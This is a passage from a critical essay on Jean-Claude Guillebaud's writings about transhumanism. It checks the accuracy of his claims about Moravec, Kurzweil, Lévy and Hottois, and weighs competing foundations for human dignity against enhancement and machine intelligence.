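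Guillebaud's history of the idea also became less accurate between 2011 and 2014. In 2002 the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce sponsored a 400-page report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Its roughly fifty contributors expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to merge and enhance human abilities. In 2011 Guillebaud treated this convergence and the singularity as two separate founding ideas of transhumanism. In the 2014 talk he told Giorgini that the report had given rise to both the singularity and the techno-prophets.

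The dates rule this out. *Mind Children* was already in print when Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that machines of greater than human intelligence were imminent and would change life on Earth as much as the rise of humans had.

Guillebaud proposed a weaker link in 2017, when he wrote that it was no accident that the World Transhumanist Association issued its declaration in the same year as the report. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom and other early members had drafted the first version in 1998, the year he co-founded the association. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) traces the wish to overcome human limits back to prehistoric burials. The report mattered mainly because it gave an old ambition the backing of a government agency, and Guillebaud was right to think that worth reporting.

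He also credited Kurzweil with other people's organisations. In 2011 he wrote that Kurzweil presided over the X-Prize Foundation, which Peter Diamandis founded, and directed the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Goertzel traces to discussions on the mailing list of Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young AI theorist. In fact, Kurzweil was on the board of both. Also in 2011, Guillebaud described Singularity University, more or less correctly, as a school that opened with support from Google and NASA, but by 2014 he was calling it a creation of Google. Diamandis and Kurzweil founded it in 2008, according to Institut Diderot's *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020).

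### Pierre Lévy and "cyber-béatitude"

At the start of his 2014 reply, Guillebaud said that he tried never to fall into "cyber-béatitude", and that the French philosopher Pierre Lévy had been the first author to fall into it. *Béatitude* is the bliss of the saved in heaven, but in everyday French a *béat* smile is a foolish one. So he was accusing Lévy of being naively enthusiastic about networks, a much milder charge than the one he made against Moravec.

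Lévy made his name with *L'Intelligence collective* (1994). He observed that nobody knows everything and everybody knows something, so knowledge belongs to humanity as a whole. Institutions waste most of it because they only recognise people with the right diplomas or job titles. He hoped that networks would let people find each other's skills and combine them as needed. He wanted people to recognise and enrich one another, and he warned against worshipping the group for its own sake. This is close to the opposite of Moravec's future, because Lévy's collective intelligence needs people.

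Lévy then wrote *Cyberculture* (1997) as a report for the Council of Europe, presumably the report Guillebaud had in mind. In it he agrees with people who call him an optimist, but says he doesn't expect the internet to solve the world's problems by magic. He calls collective intelligence both a poison and a remedy, because it leaves people who can't keep up with it further behind. In the 2014 talk, Guillebaud defines a techno-prophet as someone convinced that technology will solve *all* human problems, a definition that Lévy did not meet in 1997.

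The charge fits *World philosophie* (2000) better, where Lévy celebrates the global market and the network as steps towards a united human consciousness. Anyone who shared Guillebaud's fear of the market would have been troubled by it. But Guillebaud had himself imagined cyberspace as a new continent, and his real disagreement with Lévy was about who would govern it.

### Brilliant minds or madmen

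In 2011 Guillebaud insisted that "techno-prophet" was not just a sarcastic name. He described the techno-prophets as brilliant minds and recognised academics, and warned readers not to underestimate how coherent their ideas were. He also criticised European philosophers for dismissing transhumanism as science fiction. In 2014 he said he had read the techno-prophets at length and was convinced they were *cinglés*, or crackpots. By 2017 he was writing about the "madness of these so-called scholars".

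The two judgements are partly compatible, because someone can reason well from a crazy premise. But "so-called scholars" is wrong as a description of Moravec, who ran a robotics laboratory at a leading university, and it contradicts what Guillebaud had written six years earlier.

Guillebaud was right that these ideas had influence, though he often looked for it in the wrong place. Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in 2012. But when Guillebaud told his audience in 2014 that Moravec was a prominent figure in the United States, Moravec had already gone quiet. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, which is largely about how computing power would drive AI, Gwern (2026) writes that Moravec has been publicly silent for almost two decades "despite your vindication".

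Dorthe (2019) spent years among transhumanists, mainly in the French association. In *Malédiction des objets absents*, he describes hesitant activists who struggled to get a hearing and split whenever they tried to form a political party. He observes that critics of transhumanism rarely mention these activists and talk vaguely about Silicon Valley instead. Guillebaud did mention militant groups, but he put them alongside powerful lobbies, as though they had similar means.

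He also groups together thinkers who disagree about the fate of ordinary humans, the issue that matters most to him. Moravec expects robots to replace us as children replace their parents, while Kurzweil expects us to merge with the machines. Max More, who founded the Extropian movement, imagined a superior human overflowing with benevolence, which Goertzel found hard to reconcile with Moravec's detachment. In 2014 Guillebaud said that all the techno-prophets have a radical hatred of Christianity, a view he credited to Dupuy. The Extropians openly opposed religion, but Dorthe has a section on religious transhumanists, and Guillebaud himself had compared Kurzweil with the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. In the same talk he introduced the techno-prophets through the physicist Steven Weinberg, whose "final theory" was supposedly going to explain everything about life. Weinberg was writing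 about the basic laws of physics, and said that finding them would leave most of science still to do.

Other French critics did some of this too. Gorz (2003), a philosopher and political ecologist, also put Moravec and Kurzweil together in *… Ou vers une civilisation posthumaine ?*, along with Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who expected a war between humans and machines. He even strengthened a quotation from Moravec, having him say that species never survive a meeting with superior competitors, where Moravec wrote "almost never".

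But Gorz also argued that Moravec was wrong. He said that intelligence has to choose its own goals, and that creatures choose goals because they feel hunger, fear and desire, so a program taken out of a living body would have no reason to do anything. Moravec could reply that an accurate copy of a brain would include its desires, and that he had already promised the copy a body, but the two would still disagree about whether a simulated need is a real one.

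Guillebaud got closest to an argument of this kind in 2017. If the brain is only a complex set of neural circuits, he wrote, one can imagine loading its contents onto a hard disk and having the whole person without the burden of a body. He called this madness. But if the conclusion follows from the premise, he needed to show that the premise is false. He didn't do this, and moved on to Dupuy and cybernetics.

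Guillebaud conceded too much, because the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone can believe that neurons produce the whole mind and still think that a person is one particular living brain, which a copy would only resemble. To conclude that a person could be transferred to a hard disk, Moravec also needed his claim that a person is a pattern. Guillebaud could have attacked that claim without giving up anything he believed about science.

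## Whether human dignity needs a boundary with machines

Guillebaud never refuted the claim that a person is a pattern a computer could run. That would be a serious gap if human dignity depended on whether the claim is true, but much of what he wrote about dignity has little to do with how the brain works.

### What Guillebaud rests human status on

By Richardson's account, Guillebaud's *Le principe d'humanité* (2001) treats the Nuremberg Code as the ethical standard that defined humanity's framework and frontiers. American judges included the Code in their 1947 judgment convicting Nazi doctors of experimenting on prisoners. Its first rule requires the subject's voluntary consent, and another lets the subject stop the experiment. Guillebaud connected the Code with the idea that everyone "is the same in the end" and wanted similar limits on the economy, information technology and biotechnology.

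The Nuremberg Code is a good example of a limit, but it doesn't define what a human being is. The judges assumed a difference between humans and animals, since they wanted researchers to try procedures on animals first. They had no reason to mention machines, and their rules would be just as sound if the brain turned out to be a computer.

By 2017 Guillebaud was writing about death, arguing that mortality entirely defines the human condition and is not a regrettable flaw in it. In his view, we belong to the human species because we are mortal and, unlike animals, know it. He also takes an argument from Hans Jonas, the German philosopher who wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility*, that if people abolished death they would have to abolish birth too. The world would then contain only old people who already knew each other, with no one new to surprise them.

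Jonas gives a good reason not to want immortality for everybody, but it is harder to derive equal status from that reason. A newborn doesn't know that it will die, and someone with advanced dementia may have forgotten, yet the principle of humanity is meant to protect both. Guillebaud could reply that he was describing a condition all humans share, whether or not they know it, but that leaves only mortality, which animals share too.

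Birth might have given Guillebaud a better basis for human dignity, because it has no degrees and requires no skill that a machine could acquire. *Droits de l'homme et anthropogenèse du transposthumain* points out that the rights declared in France in 1789 belong to the being *born* human.

Another difficulty is Guchet's (2017) argument that the way a living being came into existence doesn't in itself change its moral status. A cloned calf deserves no worse treatment than other calves, and children conceived with medical help have the same rights as other children. The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois (2022) recalls a similar example in *¿Qué papel tiene el principio de dignidad en la toma de decisiones?*, a lecture he gave around 2010. In 1999, the members of Belgium's bioethics committee, including Hottois, disagreed about human cloning. But they all agreed that if a clone were born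 despite a ban, none of their arguments could count against its dignity as a human being.

Guillebaud could accept this about clones, since a clone is still born. But he would find it harder to limit Guchet's reasoning to clones. If origins don't matter, nobody could deny status to an artificial mind just because engineers had built it. They would have to show that it lacked something else.

### Once "human" has degrees

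Guillebaud's reason for wanting a boundary is mostly practical. He thinks that once people accept degrees of humanity, they will start ranking one another. He opposes this with the Christian conviction that there is only one humanity. His example in 2017 is the Valladolid debate of 1550–1551, which Charles V called to discuss the treatment of the indigenous peoples of the Americas. In Guillebaud's telling, the question was whether they were human at all. The theologian Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, relying on Aristotle, said they had no souls. The Dominican Bartolomé de Las Casas answered with Paul's letter to the Galatians, in which there is no longer Jew or Greek, slave or free, because all are one in Christ.

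This account is closer to Jean-Claude Carrière's 1992 novel about the Valladolid debate than to the history. Pope Paul III had already declared in 1537 that the Indigenous peoples of the Americas were truly human, and the scholars at Valladolid argued mainly about whether Spain could justly conquer them before converting them. Sepúlveda thought they were human but so inferior in reason that others ought to rule them.

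The accurate version supports Guillebaud's fear of ranking fairly well, but it supports his remedy less. Sepúlveda could admit that people were human and still place them at the bottom of a scale, without any theory that confused humans with machines. He was also a Christian theologian, so the Christian idea of equality had not settled the matter even among theologians.

Guillebaud applies the same fear to human enhancement. He quotes Pierre Legendre, a French jurist and psychoanalyst, who told *Le Figaro* in December 2015 that we risk entering a "post-Hitlerian" society (*post-hitlérienne*). As Guillebaud explains it, if we produce enhanced people, everyone who remains in the natural state will be subhuman by contrast. Hitler also divided humanity into supermen and submen.

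This argument relies too heavily on the words "by contrast". Someone who has had laser surgery may see better than someone who needs glasses, but neither has become subhuman. A difference in ability becomes a difference in status only where people already believe that status follows ability, which the principle of humanity denies. Moreover, the Nazis ranked people mainly by ancestry and used the state to murder those they ranked lowest, whereas Guillebaud's article describes entrepreneurs, lobbies and research programmes.

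The comparison fits another part of Nazi policy better. From 1933 the German state sterilised people it considered hereditarily ill, and from 1939 doctors killed disabled patients whose lives officials had judged not worth living. Both policies ranked people by ability and usefulness. If parents could buy abilities for their children, people might come to see those without them as mistakes that someone should have prevented. That fear is reasonable, but a firm line between humans and machines would do little to stop this from happening.

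Nick Bostrom defends enhancement but, in Hottois's summary, grants that enhanced people might treat the rest as inferior. He denies that they must, since slavery and genocide predate advanced technology. Hottois asks why enhanced people couldn't be *more* tolerant and benevolent than we are. Perhaps they could, but an equal right is worth having because it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the strong, and Guillebaud would be right to insist on keeping it.

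### Suffering or agreement

Few critics aimed the main objections at Guillebaud himself. Ryoa Chung did in her review of the book. Pierre Giorgini debated him in person in 2014 but ended up agreeing with nearly everything he said. The other critics were answering arguments like his, and most don't mention him.

One alternative is to base moral status on the capacity to suffer, as Peter Singer does. Singer objects to the word "dignity" because it ranks humans above other species by assuming they have superior worth. On his view, we owe nothing to a machine that can't suffer, however clever it is, and advances in machines don't change what we owe to people who can suffer. Protecting humans would therefore not require a difference in kind between them and machines.

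Guillebaud's best reply is that a person can be wronged without suffering. In 2008 the Belgian committee considered a treatment that stops the growth of children with severe mental disabilities. Its opinion includes the objection that the treatment deprives a person of dignity, which a child might lose without feeling pain, though the committee also conceded that both sides could appeal to dignity. Dijon (2021), in *La dignité de la condition humaine*, similarly criticises another jurist, Marc Cottereau, for treating dignity as the absence of cruelty. Suffering also comes in degrees, so anyone who bases status on it has to explain why status does not come in degrees too.

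Another possibility is that people decide to treat one another as equals. UNESCO cites the preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which bases freedom and justice on the *recognition* of the dignity inherent in every member of the human family. The drafters believed that people already had this dignity, but they didn't have to agree on where it came from. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's preparatory work, reported that the participants agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

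The worry is that people can withdraw what they have agreed to. Guillebaud wanted a status that no majority could vote away, and he has a point, since governments have stripped minorities of their rights through properly enacted laws. But a deeper foundation doesn't remove the problem, because believers also have to keep acting on their belief. The people who conquered the Americas officially held that all souls were equal before God.

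### Losing the monopoly of intelligence

Explaining how people think doesn't stop them from thinking, so brain science alone doesn't threaten dignity. Guillebaud could answer that he was worried about what people would do with the explanation. Hottois (2013), in *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, gives him some support. He describes an argument in the 2002 American report on converging technologies that, at the scale of atoms, no absolute difference remains between inert and thinking matter or between human, machine and animal. On this argument, nature put all of them together by tinkering, so there is no reason engineers shouldn't try to improve the result.

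This is the slide Guillebaud feared, in the words of a philosopher who was fairly sympathetic to enhancement. It still leaves out a step, because even if engineers are technically able to alter someone's brain, whether they may do so depends at least on that person's consent, as the judges at Nuremberg had already said about experiments.

A boundary based on ability is harder to defend. In *Por una aproximación humanista no reaccionaria a la IA*, Jurado González (2023) criticises humanists who defend human uniqueness by listing what machines will never do. He compares them with believers who use God to explain whatever science has not yet explained, and who have to retreat each time science advances. He doesn't name them, but the criticism applies to Guillebaud's complaint in 2001 about people who expected computers to write poems. It mostly doesn't apply to his later position, because a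 machine that can write a proof or a poem still has no birth or death. Jurado González recommends giving dignity to human wretchedness, which is close to Guillebaud's attachment to the fragility of life.

Max Dauchet, an emeritus professor at the University of Lille, thinks the retreat is worth celebrating. In *Une seconde révolution*, Dauchet (2023) compares artificial intelligence with Copernicus's discovery that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe. He argues that humans, having lost that privilege, claimed that only they possessed reason, and that their arrogance led them into ecological disaster. He expects the laws of information to be as universal as those of physics. He would rather call AI "machine intelligence", since nobody talked of "artificial flight" when engineers invented the aeroplane. He thinks that if people accept that they have no monopoly on reason, they may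 become humbler and see themselves as part of nature again.

Dauchet doesn't mention Guillebaud but reaches a surprisingly similar position. He says that machines can help to plan a pension reform but not deal with questions about the end of life, because our own life and death are at stake. This may not remain true as a claim about ability, since a machine might give a dying patient excellent advice. It makes more sense as a claim about who has the right to decide.

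By Dauchet's own account, people's pride in reason gave rise to the Enlightenment, humanism and human rights. Guillebaud could fairly ask what will support those rights once the pride has gone, a question Dauchet doesn't address. Dauchet hopes for a more fraternal humanism, but humility about our intelligence doesn't guarantee it, because people who learn that they aren't special may conclude that other people aren't either.

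### The dispute with Hottois

Guillebaud made his sharpest accusation in this area against Hottois. In the 2014 exchange recorded by Giorgini and Guillebaud, he recalled a public quarrel with Hottois and said that Hottois wanted people to give up thinking when faced with technological research and let it run by itself, as "a process without a subject".

Hottois doesn't name Guillebaud in his lecture on dignity or in his other lectures and interviews on science from these years, but what he says there contradicts the charge that he refuses to think. In an interview in *FORUM de la Responsabilité Scientifique*, Hottois (2006) says that a sense of social responsibility has to correct research that proceeds without regard to anything else, and he calls for "active prudence". In *De l'intérêt de la sf pour les débats autour des technosciences*, he wants independent committees, drawn from many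 disciplines and convictions, to discuss the ethical questions. He had called this approach "accompanying" the technosciences since the 1990s. It can be criticized as vague, and Gnahy, in *Hottoisian Accompaniment of Technoscience*, asks whether a divided society could ever agree on one form of it.

The phrase came from Ellul, which made it an odd one to use against Hottois. Hottois's *La technoscience* describes Ellul as a kind of archetype of hostility to technology, who exaggerated its independence to the point of caricature. Guillebaud may have remembered an earlier Hottois, since Ellul wrote the preface to one of Hottois's books in 1984. Or he may have been reacting to something Hottois did say in 2006, that nobody should declare any limit uncrossable in advance and for good. Guillebaud, who told the same audience in 2014 that Christianity is a limit that will prevent transgressions,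 must have heard this as surrender.

They disagreed mainly about whether an appeal to dignity can settle a question. Hottois had seen people try this when he belonged to the ethics group that advised on the first article of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Most of the group wanted the article to name dignity and freedom side by side, so that people could use each to check abuses of the other. The drafters gave the first article to dignity alone and banned reproductive cloning in Article 3. Hottois concluded that the word "dignity" often brings in beliefs that people have not agreed to. Bioethicists who quote Kant on the worth of persons, for instance, rarely mention that he also postulated an immortal soul.

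He goes too far when he warns that a ban based on sacred dignity leads logically to a ban on criticising it. The first article of Germany's constitution has declared human dignity inviolable since 1949, and Germans still argue freely about embryos and cloning. Guillebaud is open about his premises in 2017, when he quotes Saint Paul. But Paul makes people one "in Jesus Christ", which gives an atheist no reason to treat them as equals.

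Despite their quarrel, Guillebaud and Hottois agreed in part. Hottois called the transhumanist picture of evolution "dangerous" because applying it brutally could lead to a barbaric world, and he rejected any future in which the strongest dominate. La Vie des idées (2018) describes the approach of his last book on the subject as "deflationary". He focused on the most careful transhumanist thinkers, and Guillebaud on the prophets.

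### Choosing which techniques to adopt

Guillebaud's practical conclusion was moderate. He wanted citizens, rather than engineers and investors, to decide which techniques to adopt. He denied being a technosceptic, and he praised the Convivialist Manifesto of June 2013, which he had helped to write, as "not technophobic, but squarely critical". The sociologist Alain Caillé's anti-utilitarian movement, MAUSS, had launched the manifesto, and about fifty researchers from some twenty countries took part. Guillebaud criticised Giorgini for describing technological change without mentioning power, domination or violence. By then he had added the decline of Western dominance and the ecological crisis to the three great changes in his 2001 book.

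The manifesto also best answers the objection about religion. Its first principle is that there is only one humanity, which everyone must respect in each of its members, whatever their religion, wealth or origin. This is nearly the principle of humanity, and people can sign the manifesto without believing in God or holding any theory of the mind.

Guillebaud and Hottois both wanted public discussion to govern research, but they differed about who should lead it. Hottois spent years on ethics committees, which Guillebaud distrusted. A society that chooses its techniques might choose enhancement. Hottois could accept that result if the people concerned consented and the rules protected everyone else. Guillebaud would have had to say which choices a free society may not make, and persuade people who don't share his faith.
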